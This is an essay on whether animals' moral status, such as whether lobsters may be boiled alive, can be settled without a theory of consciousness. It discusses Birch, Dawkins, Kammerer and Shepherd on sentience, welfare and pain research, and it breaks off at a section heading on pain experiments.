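# Whether moral status can be settled more easily than the nature of consciousness

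## The two questions and the terms they use

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have duties to it. Humans have moral status, and many philosophers think animals do too because they can suffer. But suffering is a conscious state, and no explanation of consciousness is generally accepted. Some philosophers and animal scientists think people can study pain and suffering, and largely agree on how to treat animals, without first explaining consciousness. Others think that asking whether an animal really suffers raises the same unsolved problem.

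The British government had to decide whether boiling lobsters alive was acceptable, although nobody in its environment department, Defra, could say what consciousness is. In December 2025, Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England* promised guidance saying that live boiling "is not an acceptable killing method". The department had a scientific review from the London School of Economics, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, in which Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) drew on more than 300 studies and found "substantial" evidence that lobsters have feelings. They advised a ban on boiling alive wherever a more humane method is available, unless effective electrical stunning comes first. If they are right, the stakes are large. Lobsters are decapod crustaceans, as are crabs and shrimps, and farms alone raise at least 250 billion decapods a year,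 according to an estimate that Browning and Birch (2022) repeat in *Animal sentience*.

### Three questions in one decision

A government that rules on lobsters takes a position, knowingly or not, on three matters:

- What is consciousness, and why does the activity of a nervous system come with any experience?
- Which beings are conscious, and are lobsters among them? (Philosophers call this the distribution question.)
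- How should people treat a being, given what they know or suspect about its feelings?

Public argument tends to merge these questions. Lord Goldsmith, then the minister for animal welfare, responded to the *Review* in a statement reprinted in a notice of it. He said, "The science is now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain," and therefore it was only right that the law should cover them. His first claim answers the distribution question. The second is about treatment, and it follows only if the law ought to cover whatever can feel pain. That premise is easy to miss because most listeners would grant it.

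The same division appears in the campaigners' case. *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) summarises a letter in which The Animal Law Foundation and its allies compare killing methods. Boiling can take several minutes, while a competent person can split a lobster lengthwise in ten seconds or less, so the letter calls the suffering caused by boiling "avoidable". Timing the two methods is enough to check that the longer death is avoidable, but whether it involves suffering depends on the distribution question. *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (Restaurant Online, 2025) reports a YouGov poll in which almost 80% of the British public called live boiling unacceptable *if* the animals experience pain. That figure measures agreement about treatment and leaves open whether the animals do experience pain.

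A person's answer to the distribution question doesn't determine their view on treatment. One person may be sure that lobsters feel pain and still approve of boiling them alive, because she gives their pain very little weight. Another may doubt that lobsters feel anything and still support a ban in case they do. People who agree that the pain counts may also disagree about how far restrictions should go. A bill before New York City's council would forbid restaurants to boil crustaceans alive, but Species Unite's *No Animal Deserves to Be Boiled Alive* notes that diners could still eat them.

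It is harder to say how far the distribution question depends on the nature of consciousness. People could tell magnets from other stones long before anyone could explain magnetism, because they could see magnets pull iron, but consciousness has no test that everyone accepts. Browning and Birch take an example from the philosopher Matthias Michel. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, backs away from a strong salt solution, but hardly anyone thinks it is in pain, because it has no nervous system. Sceptics about fish pain reason similarly from fish's lack of a neocortex, the part of the brain most closely associated with conscious experience in humans. Why should lacking a nervous system rule out pain, but lacking a neocortex not? Browning and Birch think a good answer requires a better theory of consciousness than anyone now has.

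### Consciousness, feeling and pain

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) separates two things that the word "consciousness" covers. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, and there is something it feels like to be a creature that has it. Smelling coffee and having a headache are both phenomenally conscious states. Block concedes that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, and that all anyone can do is point to examples. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. A man who sees rain through the window can conclude that he needs an umbrella, pick one up, and tell his wife that it is raining, so his sight of the rain is access-conscious. Block calls such information "poised" for these uses, and Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, explains being poised as a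 kind of disposition. The information has to be ready for use, whether or not the man uses it.

Phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness usually occur together. Block's well-known example of the first without the second is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a drill has been pounding outside for some time. He suggests that she was hearing it all along, but that until noon the noise was not available for her to think or talk about. The distinction matters for animals because an experimenter can watch a crab use information about a threat, but watching does not obviously show whether the crab's state feels like anything, which is a question about phenomenal consciousness.

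The hard problem, which the philosopher David Chalmers named in the 1990s, is to explain why physical processes come with phenomenal consciousness at all. Scientists can trace how light from a tomato reaches the eye and how the brain uses it to tell a ripe one from a green one. A person who knows all this can still ask why the ripe one looks like anything to her.

Browning and Birch note that "sentience" has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense it is the capacity for any experience, and in the narrow sense, which debates about animal law generally use, it is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A dog that enjoys lying by the fire and hates its bath is sentient in the narrow sense. A creature that saw colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient in that sense. In *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests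 and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2020) takes seriously the possibility that insects are like this.

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of damaging stimuli. It can occur without pain. Someone who touches a hot pan pulls their hand away before it hurts, and under a general anaesthetic, a patient's nerves still detect the surgeon's cuts while the patient feels nothing. DeGrazia defines pain as an unpleasant sensory experience of the kind that usually goes with bodily damage or the threat of it. He considers nociception, or something that works like it, ordinarily necessary for pain but never sufficient.

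Apparent pain falls between nociception and pain. It is observable behaviour and physiology of the kind that accompany pain in humans, described without assuming that the animal feels anything. A dog that treads on glass, yelps and holds up its paw shows apparent pain. Rainbow trout also showed it in experiments that Browning and Birch review. After an injection of acetic acid, the fish rubbed their lips on the walls and floor of the tank and their gills beat faster, and morphine greatly reduced these effects. Two observers who disagree about whether fish feel pain can still agree on how often a trout rubbed its lips.

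Valence is the positive or negative character of a state, and writers easily confuse the word's two senses. In the functional sense, a state has negative valence if the creature avoids it, as a paramecium does when it backs away from salt. In the felt sense, the state has to feel bad, as the taste of bitter medicine does to a child. "Welfare" has the same two senses. Functional welfare is an animal's health and its access to what it seeks, whether or not it feels anything, and experienced welfare is how its life feels to it. The biologist Marian Dawkins has argued for a functional conception, while Birch and many welfare scientists include feeling.

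### Why suffering looks like the place to start

*Moral Status*, a chapter of David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum's *A Theory of Bioethics* (2021), gives a formal definition of the term: a being X has moral status if and only if moral agents have obligations about how they treat X, and they have those obligations for X's sake. Someone who destroys a beautiful painting may well do wrong, but she wrongs the owner, not the painting. A dog has moral status if kicking it is wrong because of what the kick does to the dog, and not only because it upsets the dog's owner.

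The idea that the capacity to suffer settles who has moral status goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he compared the treatment of animals with slavery and asked where anyone could draw the line. He rejected reason and speech as criteria because a grown horse or dog reasons and communicates better than a newborn baby. He thought the question that mattered was "Can they suffer?"

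In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer turned the question into a principle, equal consideration of interests. Similar interests count the same whoever has them, and a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have interests at all. Kicking a stone along the road does it no harm, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. Equal consideration can call for different treatment. A slap that makes a baby scream may hardly bother a horse, so applying the principle means comparing the pain each feels rather than the force of the slap.

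DeGrazia and Millum argue that all and only sentient beings have moral status. On their account, moral status requires interests, meaning a stake in how things go. A being has such a stake only if it has a point of view from which things can go better or worse, and only beings with pleasant or unpleasant experiences have such a point of view. People who credit plants with moral status probably reject the claim that interests require a point of view, and hold that a thing can have interests merely by being alive.

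In DeGrazia and Millum's version of the principle, causing moderate pain is equally problematic whichever being feels it. But a person has projects and relationships that a simple animal lacks, so her life normally takes priority, and some beings have rights that block trade-offs while others have no such rights. Two people could accept all of this and still disagree about whether it is permissible to kill a lobster painlessly for food.

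### What "rigorous" and "consensus" could mean

Calling the study of suffering rigorous enough for consensus might mean that everyone uses the same definitions. This is a modest demand, but failing to meet it can produce apparent contradictions. Block describes seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence who had a single word for heat and temperature. When they judged heat sources by whether they could melt paraffin, source A came out hotter than source B. When they judged by how much ice each source melted in a given time, B came out hotter than A. The results seemed to conflict because one word covered two different quantities, and a literature in which "pain" sometimes means nociception and sometimes means a feeling has the same problem.

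Rigour might also mean repeatable measures. The review behind the British policy used the marker method, in which researchers find traits that go with conscious processing in humans and look for them in other species. Birch and colleagues chose eight criteria, including nociceptors, brain regions that integrate information, and a response to injury that changes under anaesthetics or painkillers, and graded their confidence that a species met each one. High confidence on three criteria makes the evidence of sentience "substantial", on five "strong", and on seven "very strong". Lobsters and crayfish met the three criteria named here. DeGrazia lists six kinds of evidence and treats nociception and a suitable brain as indispensable. Under his rule, the same three results would make a case of intermediate strength. Two teams could apply either scheme to the same studies and compare their scores.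 Whether the scores correspond to feeling is a separate question, and Birch and colleagues say that no single criterion is conclusive.

A third standard is validity, which means that the conclusion follows from the premises. One valid argument is that causing avoidable pain is wrong, boiling a lobster causes it avoidable pain, and therefore boiling a lobster is wrong. Another is that pain requires a neocortex, lobsters have none, and therefore lobsters feel no pain. These arguments can't both have true premises. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to say which premise they deny, which is useful, but validity doesn't show which premises are true.

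Or the consensus might be only about what to do. Scientists who are convinced that lobsters suffer and officials who merely think the risk too great can support the same ban. Such agreement can cover less than it seems to. In its *Crustacean welfare statement* (2026), the Shellfish Association of Great Britain, a trade body, accepts that the law against avoidable pain at killing seems to cover these animals already, and notes that the government had not told traders what the law requires in practice.

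Agreement on cases is therefore different from agreement on a theory. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to torment a dog. Immanuel Kant agreed, but his reason was that cruelty to animals makes people cruel to one another, and he thought the dog itself had no moral status. Two followers of Singer, by contrast, can share an ethical theory but disagree about the moral status of lobsters because only one of them thinks lobsters can feel.

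### The claim and the reply

The claim is that questions of moral status are easier to settle than the nature of consciousness. Scientists can observe and rigorously study apparent pain, how it responds to painkillers, and what animals will give up to avoid injury. So the public can largely agree on how to treat animals that show these signs before anyone solves the hard problem of consciousness.

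The reply is that suffering matters morally only because it is felt. Every observable sign of suffering could in principle occur in a creature that feels nothing, so settling moral status requires at least part of a theory of consciousness to determine which signs indicate feeling, and in which animals.

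## Arguments for studying suffering without defining consciousness

Marian Stamp Dawkins, an Oxford biologist who has long studied the welfare of farmed poultry, thinks animal welfare science should leave consciousness out of its definitions. In 1988 she equated concern for welfare with concern for "the subjective feelings of animals", especially suffering and pain (quoted in Birch 2022, *Should Animal Welfare Be Defined in Terms of Consciousness?*). In *Animal welfare with and without consciousness* (2017), she called that view mistaken and argued for a definition that does not mention feelings.

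In the slides of a later talk with the same title, Dawkins (2018) set out the difficulty that worries her as a short argument:

1. People care about animal welfare because they believe that animals are conscious and can suffer.
2. The normal methods of science cannot investigate consciousness.
3. So the normal methods of science cannot investigate animal welfare.
4. So there cannot be a science of animal welfare.

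Welfare scientists reject this conclusion, and Dawkins lists four ways they do so in *Animal welfare and the paradox of animal consciousness*. Some think animal consciousness poses no special problem for research. Some admit the problem but study the behaviour and physiology that accompany consciousness. Some expect better methods to solve it. Others, including Dawkins, think we won't be able to explain consciousness for the foreseeable future and that welfare science can do without an explanation. She accepts that people care about welfare because they think animals suffer, but she denies that scientists must include this reason in their definition of welfare. Similarly, an engineer can test a girder without a theory of death, even though people want strong bridges because they don't want anyone to die.

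Dawkins thinks consciousness is difficult to study in animals for reasons beyond the hard problem. Humans can often do the same thing with or without awareness. A pianist who once had to attend to every note later plays the piece automatically. This weakens the simplest argument for animal feelings, which is that animals behave as people do when they are hurt or afraid. A hen that runs from a hawk may feel fear, or she may be reacting without awareness, as people sometimes do before they notice a threat. Brains also differ between species. In humans and other primates, one part of the brain identifies a taste and another then registers how pleasant it is. Rodents' brains have no such clear division, so a rat and a person can learn the same thing about a flavour through different circuits.

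Dawkins says that many species may have feelings much like human ones, but she worries about what will happen to animals if their protection has to wait for proof. In *What Do Animals Want?*, she says it is "not good for animals" to rest the ethical case on a problem that has baffled people for years.

### Health and what the animal wants

Dawkins proposes defining good animal welfare as being healthy and having what the animal wants. Health is the less controversial part. People don't need a view about consciousness to see that something is wrong when hens peck out one another's feathers, pigs bite one another's tails, or dairy cows go lame. Scientists can also measure how long animals live and look for signs of prolonged stress, such as enlarged adrenal glands.

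She uses "wanting" to mean a pattern of behaviour rather than a feeling. An animal wants something if it chooses that thing over the alternatives, comes back for more, or learns a task to get it. This is valence in the functional sense.

Dawkins illustrates why health is not enough with the example of a migratory bird in a cage. The bird has plenty of food, no predators and a much better chance of survival than in the wild, but when the migration season comes it still spends hours fluttering against the bars. Natural selection favoured a strong urge to leave early, because birds that left before conditions got worse survived better than those that left late. The caged bird still has this urge, although it has no need to go anywhere. If the cage keeps frustrating the urge, the bird may undergo the bodily changes that biologists call stress. A vet who checked only its weight and plumage might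 find nothing wrong. Dawkins thinks its welfare is obviously poor, and that an observer can see this without deciding whether the bird feels frustrated.

But wants are not enough either, because animals, like people, don't always choose what is good for them in the long run.

Knowing what an animal wants also helps scientists interpret other measurements. Corticosteroids, the so-called stress hormones, rise when an animal meets a predator, but they also rise when it expects food or sex, so a high reading is ambiguous. Being chased by a predator is natural for many animals, but it is hard to argue that a captive animal is worse off without it. Dawkins would ask whether the animal chooses to be chased. She would apply the same test to perches and toys that regulations call enrichment. If the animals ignore them and are no healthier with them, she sees little reason to think their lives have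 improved.

She also claims that people with very different views about animals can use the two criteria. A farmer who thinks hens feel nothing still has reasons to want healthy ones, because they need less medication and produce safer food. Someone who is sure that hens suffer wants them healthy for their own sake, so the two can agree on how to run the barn even though they disagree about whether hens are conscious.

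This argument works best where the animal's interests match its owner's. The caged bird is a harder case, because it is already healthy and setting it free wouldn't benefit its owner. An owner who thinks the bird feels nothing can accept every measurement and still ask why he should pay for what it wants. Dawkins offers her definition as a further argument for taking welfare seriously, and says it doesn't replace the view that animals matter because they are conscious. She doesn't claim that it answers this owner.

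Dawkins concedes more in *Who is Conscious?* (2026), a Rorotoko essay about her latest book. She says that what people eat and wear, and whether they keep animals in zoos, depend on which animals they think are conscious. Her opponents would agree, but she doesn't think people need scientific proof before they act. She says she can accept that a dog is conscious, think it wrong to harm it, and support laws to protect it, while admitting that she does not know scientifically whether it is conscious. So people can settle how to treat dogs without a science of consciousness if they are willing to act on a belief that science hasn't confirmed. Nearly everyone is willing to do this for dogs, but far fewer people are for lobsters.

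Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote a report on the distribution question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that researchers can study the mechanisms of nociception without studying consciousness, and that their findings could help prevent the usual causes of pain. If an animal is conscious, reducing its nociception probably reduces its pain. But he adds that pain can occur without nociception, as it does in some people after a stroke and perhaps in dreams. If animals can have this kind of pain, they may suffer in ways that are difficult to detect.

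### The challenge from unconscious affect

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who led the British government's review of lobsters and octopuses, thinks Dawkins has one strong argument and at least two weak ones.

The hard problem is a weak reason for doubt about animal consciousness. The argument is that nobody understands how the human brain produces experience, so nobody knows what to look for in other species. Birch replies that this would also leave people without evidence that other humans are conscious. People do have such evidence, because they tell one another what they feel, and the best explanation of what they say is usually that they do feel it. Whether the behaviour of animals that can't speak supports a similar inference is a further question, which the hard problem doesn't settle. Anyone who thinks suffering is easier to study than consciousness needs this reply too, since it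 separates having evidence of a feeling from explaining why feelings exist.

The other weak argument is that scientists disagree about the correct theory of consciousness. Birch grants this, but people also disagree about the nature of preferences and of health. If disagreement were a reason to keep something out of the definition of welfare, Dawkins would have to drop both of her own criteria.

The strong argument concerns unconscious affect. "Affect" is psychologists' term for emotions, moods and similar states. Some experiments suggest that people can have emotional reactions, such as sweating, to images they are not aware of seeing. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and his colleagues have proposed that the brain produces defensive reactions through one pathway and feelings of fear through another. Birch finds the evidence suggestive but not overwhelming, and for Dawkins's purposes he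 thinks it only has to be credible. If defensive reactions in humans can be unconscious, perhaps the reactions of a fish or a crab always are. He reconstructs her argument like this:

1. The definition of animal welfare should make it feasible, with current methods, to validate indicators of welfare with high confidence.
2. Scientists currently have no reliable way to tell conscious from unconscious affect in animals.
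3. If the definition refers to conscious affect, then without a reliable way to tell the two apart, scientists cannot validate indicators of welfare with high confidence.
4. So the definition of animal welfare should not refer to conscious affect.

Validating an indicator means showing that it tracks what it is supposed to track. For example, animals from barren cages might respond to an ambiguous sound as if it meant something bad, which some researchers call pessimism. If welfare consists of being healthy and having what they want, researchers can test this indicator by checking whether the animals also try to get out of such cages. But if welfare depends on how the animals feel, there is no independent measure of feeling to test it against.

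The argument is valid, so people who want feelings in the definition of welfare have to reject a premise. Premise 2 describes the present state of research, and better methods could make it false. Birch hopes they will, but he doesn't think they have yet. He disputes premise 1 instead, because he thinks a definition of welfare has to do more than make measurement easy.

### The paramecium

David Fraser, a welfare scientist, calls animal welfare science a mandated science, meaning that society supports it to inform policy and improve animals' lives. Birch concludes that "welfare" should refer to something that deserves high ethical priority and limits what people may do to animals. He calls this requirement "normative aptness" and thinks Dawkins's definition fails it.

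Birch's example is the paramecium, which can be healthy or unhealthy and has states that drive it to escape. When it meets acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, it swims off in another direction or discharges trichocysts, tiny threads it uses for defence. So a paramecium that cannot get away from a drop of vinegar doesn't have what it wants, and by the two criteria its welfare is poor. Yet hardly anyone would think it a serious wrong to pour vinegar into pond water. Birch says that ignoring the paramecium's states is either no ethical failing or one far less grave than ignoring the states of a conscious animal. Many people find the trout experiments, which used the same acid, troubling because the fish may feel it.

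Dawkins could reply that she was defining welfare for animals, and a paramecium is not an animal. In its discussion of species that may lack sentience, *Near and Dear?* (Arndt, van der Staay and Goerlich, 2024) counts only many-celled creatures with sensory and nervous systems as animals. But Dawkins would then have to explain why wants matter in a creature with a nervous system and not in one without. The obvious explanation is that a nervous system makes feeling possible, and this would bring consciousness back into the definition.

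She might instead say that a creature wants only what it can learn to work for. Reinforcement learning algorithms, which Birch (2022) considers in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, are a problem for this reply. These computer programs adjust what they do in response to numerical rewards. They represent some outcomes as better than others, but few people think their interests matter. The researcher Brian Tomasik thinks they have moral status, but his reason is that they may be conscious.

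The objection matters in practice because governments have to decide which invertebrates to protect. Practically every animal can fall ill and avoids some things, so the two criteria don't tell governments where to stop. But invertebrates make up more than 95% of the animal kingdom, and Arndt and colleagues think most of these species probably lack sentience. They worry that a definition of welfare that requires feelings therefore gives no guidance to someone who farms crickets. For species that lack sentience, they suggest respect for an animal's integrity, roughly its wholeness as a creature of its kind. For sentient species, they want welfare, including feelings, to remain the main guide.

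Birch's objection does little damage to the two criteria when they are used to compare living conditions for animals already assumed to matter. Someone who thinks that hens matter and has to choose between two kinds of housing can learn a lot from seeing which one the hens prefer and in which they stay healthy. She has to assume that what hens avoid is usually what feels bad to them, but that is reasonable if hens feel anything. The objection is much more damaging when the criteria are used to decide whether hens, shrimps or paramecia matter at all.

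### One concept of welfare or two

Birch suggests the labels "functional welfare" and "experienced welfare" for anyone who wants to keep both ideas, but he advises against splitting the concept. Dawkins's two criteria would define functional welfare. The welfare scientist Ian Duncan has experienced welfare in mind when he says that being ill doesn't reduce welfare but feeling ill does.

His reason comes from the study of human consciousness, where Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness split a concept in a similar way. Before that, researchers had two conflicting aims for the word "consciousness". They found it convenient to define consciousness by its connection with reporting, because their experiments relied on what people could report. But many of them had entered the field to learn why experience feels like anything. The split let scientists develop detailed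 theories of access without settling that question. In the best-known, global workspace theory, information becomes accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once. Its proponents usually present it as a theory of access, and claiming that it also explains phenomenal consciousness takes a further step.

Birch thinks Block's split between phenomenal and access consciousness has done more harm than good. Researchers can now publish work on access with little or no discussion of experience. Many presume that the function of phenomenal consciousness must have something to do with access, but few test this. Some have concluded that phenomenal consciousness is beyond the reach of science, which Block did not intend. Birch also suspects, more speculatively, that the split makes it easier for scientists to ignore ethics, because they can say that experience is what matters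 morally and that they only study access.

He fears the same would happen to animal welfare science. Most researchers would measure functional welfare and assume, without checking, that it tracks experienced welfare. He would rather keep one concept that includes both health and feelings, as the biologist Donald Broom's does, and tolerate disagreement about it while methods improve.

This recommendation is tentative and relies on a single precedent that researchers interpret differently. Birch acknowledges that defenders of the workspace theory seem to find the division of labour productive. Separate names are also useful in public debate. If one person is talking about what hens avoid and another about what hens feel, the names can help them find out whether they disagree.

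### Kammerer's argument from materialism

Birch assumes that a state an animal feels matters far more than a similar state it doesn't feel. The philosopher François Kammerer rejects this assumption in *Ethics without sentience*, arguing that if materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral weight. Materialism is the view that minds are nothing more than material processes, such as the activity of nerve cells.

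Kammerer thinks people use sentience as a "magic bullet", a single property that separates beings with a high moral status from everything else, but they disagree about what sentience is and which creatures have it. He compares it to the will of God. Believers could agree that everyone must obey it while disagreeing widely about what God wanted. In both cases people replace a moral question with a factual one that looks easier, then find they can't agree on the facts either.

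Consciousness does not seem material to the person who has it. A pain seems simple, private and directly known, unlike a pattern of activity in the brain. Kammerer thinks this leaves materialists with two options. They can accept illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, in which case it can't give anyone moral status. Or they can say that it exists and is a material process, but differs from how it seems to introspection, the mind's inspection of its own states. Kammerer has two arguments against giving phenomenal consciousness special moral weight if the second option is right.

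*The argument from justification.* People have been badly wrong about values, as most ancient Greeks were when they apparently saw nothing intrinsically bad in slavery. Pain seems to be an exception, because anyone who attends to their own pain can tell that it is bad. But this confidence relies on introspection, and Kammerer doubts that people should trust introspection about the value of pain if it is wrong about what pain is. He thinks this makes the belief that felt pain has special value as open to doubt as other moral beliefs, though it doesn't prove the belief false.

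*The argument from indeterminacy.* Suppose that human consciousness is a certain kind of broadcasting in the brain, and that an octopus's brain does something similar in some ways and different in others. Kammerer thinks there may be no fact about whether the resemblance is close enough for the octopus to be conscious, much as there may be no fact about whether a stool with a very low back is a chair. Someone who knew everything about the octopus's brain would still have to choose whether to apply the word "conscious", and it seems arbitrary to let the octopus's moral status depend on that choice.

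Kammerer suggests that ethics could rely on desires instead of consciousness. On this view, an animal's pain is bad, at least in standard cases, because it continues when the animal wants it to stop. Scientists can define a desire by what it does, so they can study it without relying on introspection. Kammerer agrees with Dawkins that welfare science should study what animals want. But Dawkins sets consciousness aside for practical reasons, until research makes more progress, while Kammerer would set it aside permanently.

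People who reject materialism can ignore the argument, as Kammerer acknowledges. Materialists can also resist it by holding that introspection is wrong about whether pain is physical but right about whether it is bad. Kammerer replies that they would have to explain why introspection is reliable on that one point. This is a fair demand, but they may be able to meet it, since someone can be completely mistaken about what a toothache is and still be right that it is awful.

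Kammerer's own proposal faces a similar demand, since he has to explain why it is bad for a creature's desires to go unsatisfied. Many people would point to how frustration feels, but Kammerer can't use that answer. He recognises the problem. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who also denies that consciousness should decide which animals matter, has said that people can go on caring about animals for whatever reason they did before. Kammerer thinks this is too optimistic, because for many people the reason was how pain feels.

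### Animals whose status may have no answer

Birch takes indeterminacy seriously too, but he thinks the moral importance of consciousness is very plausible. He defends what he calls the higher priority principle, which says that if a being's interests register in its conscious experience, they deserve higher moral priority than those of a being that behaves similarly but is not conscious. The unconscious being's interests may count for less or for nothing. In most animals, interests register as good or bad feelings, but Birch thinks they can register in other ways. He discusses Chalmers's example of a "Vulcan" who perceives, thinks and makes plans, but to whom nothing ever feels good or bad. Birch thinks it would be wrong to destroy the Vulcan for no reason, because he has goals and is aware of whether they succeed. DeGrazia and Millum, who limit moral status to beings with pleasant or unpleasant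 experiences, would have to disagree.

Birch then combines the principle with a popular form of materialism. On this view, consciousness is a physical property, but people think about it with a special concept that they apply by attending to their own experiences. Whenever people do this, at least two physical properties are present. One is a functional property, F, such as the broadcasting of information across the brain. The other, N, is the arrangement of nerve cells that produces F in humans. N probably involves the neocortex, so animals other than mammals probably lack it, but birds, fish, octopuses and crabs may well have F. Birch thinks the way people use the concept doesn't settle whether "consciousness" refers to F or to N, because they have only ever applied it first-hand where both were present.

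He illustrates the problem with an example from Carruthers. A woman calls certain districts "that sort of neighbourhood". Where she lives, all of them have little poverty and few guns. In another country she might find a district with little poverty and many guns, and it is unclear whether that district is "that sort of neighbourhood". Someone could take her there and see what she said, but nobody can take her into a crab's mind to see what she would say about it.

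The argument has three premises:

1. The higher priority principle is true.
2. For many animals other than mammals, whether their interests register in experience depends on whether their valenced states are phenomenally conscious.
3. It is indeterminate whether "phenomenal consciousness" refers to N, which these animals lack, or to F, which many of them have.

It is therefore indeterminate whether many such animals' interests deserve the higher priority. If Birch is right, neither pain research nor a theory of consciousness can settle these animals' moral status. Even if experiments showed everything that happens in a crab's brain, and scientists agreed on what F and N are, there would still be no answer to whether the crab's interests deserve the higher priority.

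To solve this problem, the philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested that a concept may refer to whichever property explains why people's predictions with it come true. One such prediction is that people are more likely to remember a stimulus if they perceived it consciously. Birch replies that F and N explain this equally well, F in terms of psychology and N in terms of nerve cells.

Even if the facts are indeterminate, people must still decide how to treat these animals. Birch considers four rules and finds a problem with each:

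- *People may treat the animal as conscious or as unconscious, provided they are consistent afterwards.* One arbitrary choice would then control a person's decisions about birds, fish, insects and perhaps robots.
- *People must treat the animal exactly as if it were conscious wherever it might suffer.* Someone who could save only one of two beings from torture would have no reason to prefer the one that was definitely conscious.
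- *People must treat the animal as if it were conscious, but the interests of definitely conscious animals always come first.* This favours mammals merely because their nerve cells are arranged like those of humans.
- *People must treat the animal as if it were conscious, but the interests of definitely conscious animals count for more.* This also favours mammals, and nobody has a principled way to say how much more.

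Birch illustrates the problem with favouring mammals by imagining a bird species that evolves human powers of reflection. These birds form their own concept of consciousness by attending to their own minds. They could then use the same reasoning to give humans a lower priority, because human brains lack the birds' arrangement of nerve cells.

Birch doesn't conclude that materialism is false, since rejecting a theory because its consequences are bleak would be wishful thinking. A materialist can avoid these consequences by rejecting the higher priority principle. Kammerer does this, and so do some philosophers who base moral status on desires or agency.

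### Desires and agency without feeling

Shepherd, in *Non-human moral status*, gives several arguments against the view that only conscious beings can have moral status. He has defended a view of that kind himself and still finds it appealing, but he no longer thinks it is secure enough to guide policy. One of his arguments appeals to human ignorance about unconscious minds. When people ask whether such a mind could contain anything valuable, they often imagine their own mind without consciousness, and it seems empty. But introspection shows them only the conscious parts of their minds, so it would miss anything of value in the unconscious parts.

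One objection is that unconscious pains don't seem to bother anyone. Shepherd borrows a reply from Carruthers, who argued in 1999 that conscious people identify only with their conscious desires. The frustration of an unconscious desire would seem to have nothing to do with them, even if it harmed them. This shows that such harm could go unnoticed, but gives little reason to think it exists.

Carruthers also described a character, Phenumb, who is conscious but feels no satisfaction when he achieves a goal. Carruthers thinks that frustrating Phenumb's desires still harms him, because the harm lies mainly in thwarted agency. Phenumb is very like the Vulcan, and Birch can explain both cases by saying that both characters are aware of what happens to their projects. So Phenumb is a problem for the view that moral status requires pleasure or pain, but not for the view that it requires only consciousness.

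The paramecium doesn't settle the matter either, since it lacks both feelings and complicated desires. Birch can say it matters little or not at all because it feels nothing, and Kammerer can say it matters little because its desires, if it has any, are extremely simple. Kammerer thinks desires come in many degrees, and that caring about another creature's flourishing counts for more than the most basic kinds of wanting. A better test case would be a being with complicated aims and no experience.

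In one argument, Shepherd imagines that the organisers of a mediocre music festival want to clear a field. If the field contains a simple creature, something like a snail, with about 60,000 neurons and no consciousness, perhaps it is fine to kill it. But the field might instead be home to creatures that are also unconscious, but that raise young, form relationships and carry out long-term plans. Someone who thinks moral status requires consciousness should regard killing them as no worse than uprooting trees. Shepherd leans towards thinking that they deserve protection.

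It is hard to know how much weight this intuition deserves. Someone who pictures a creature looking after its young will probably picture it caring about them, and may be reacting to feelings that the example rules out. And if people can't imagine an unconscious mind well enough to tell that it has no value, as Shepherd's argument from ignorance claims, they probably can't imagine it well enough to tell that it has some.

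Views based on desires may also grant moral status to too many things. Some researchers think even bacteria value things in a rudimentary way, and Kammerer is prepared to place them at the bottom of his scale. When a referee asked Shepherd whether his view might give plants moral status, he replied that people should be open to changing their minds about plants if the evidence points that way. This is easy to accept if bacteria and plants matter only very slightly, but there are enormous numbers of them, and neither philosopher says how to add up their moral claims.

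Views based on more demanding kinds of agency grant moral status to far fewer beings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start their paper on AI systems, *Artificial Persons*, from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a full and equal member of society must have two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so a being without feelings could in principle be a person. They expect the objection that this ignores suffering, and reply that what humans owe one another can't be reduced to promoting good feelings and preventing bad ones.

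That may be right about humans, but lobsters have no sense of justice, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar allow that sentience may be the basis of duties to animals. They also say that nobody really disputes the sentience of pigs, "but it doesn't do them much good". If so, people can agree that an animal suffers without agreeing to treat it much better.

### What each side has to defend

Shepherd has the least to defend, because he needs only the premise that people should not be confident that moral status requires consciousness. He can then ask for policies that also protect animals on grounds other than consciousness. Kammerer has to defend materialism and the claim that if introspection is wrong about the nature of pain, people shouldn't trust it about pain's badness. He also needs a reason to think that unfelt desires matter.

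Dawkins has to defend premise 1 of the challenge from unconscious affect, the claim that scientists should define welfare in a way that lets them validate their measures now. That premise is enough for comparing the conditions in which people keep animals. To show that people have duties to an animal, she must also argue either that its wants matter even if it feels nothing, or that it probably feels them.

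Birch has to defend the higher priority principle. He also needs his own argument about indeterminacy to fail, because otherwise there is no fact about whether the interests of crabs deserve that priority. Welfare science can use his definition with confidence only if someone makes premise 2 false by finding a reliable way to tell conscious from unconscious affect in animals.

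## Experiments on pain in animals

Experiments on animals can't yet tell felt pain from an unfelt state with the same effects. But they can rule out some explanations of an animal's behaviour that don't involve pain, starting with reflex.

Reflexes can look a lot like pain. Birch and colleagues describe how arms cut from common octopuses pull back from acid, fresh water and the pinch of forceps but not from a gentle touch. Hardly anyone thinks a severed arm suffers. In *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, Robert Elwood, a biologist who has spent years testing crustaceans, defines a reflex as a short-term reaction to a stimulus, regardless of the animal's other needs. In the main tests for pain, researchers look for behaviour that doesn't fit this definition.

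### Tending wounds and avoiding places

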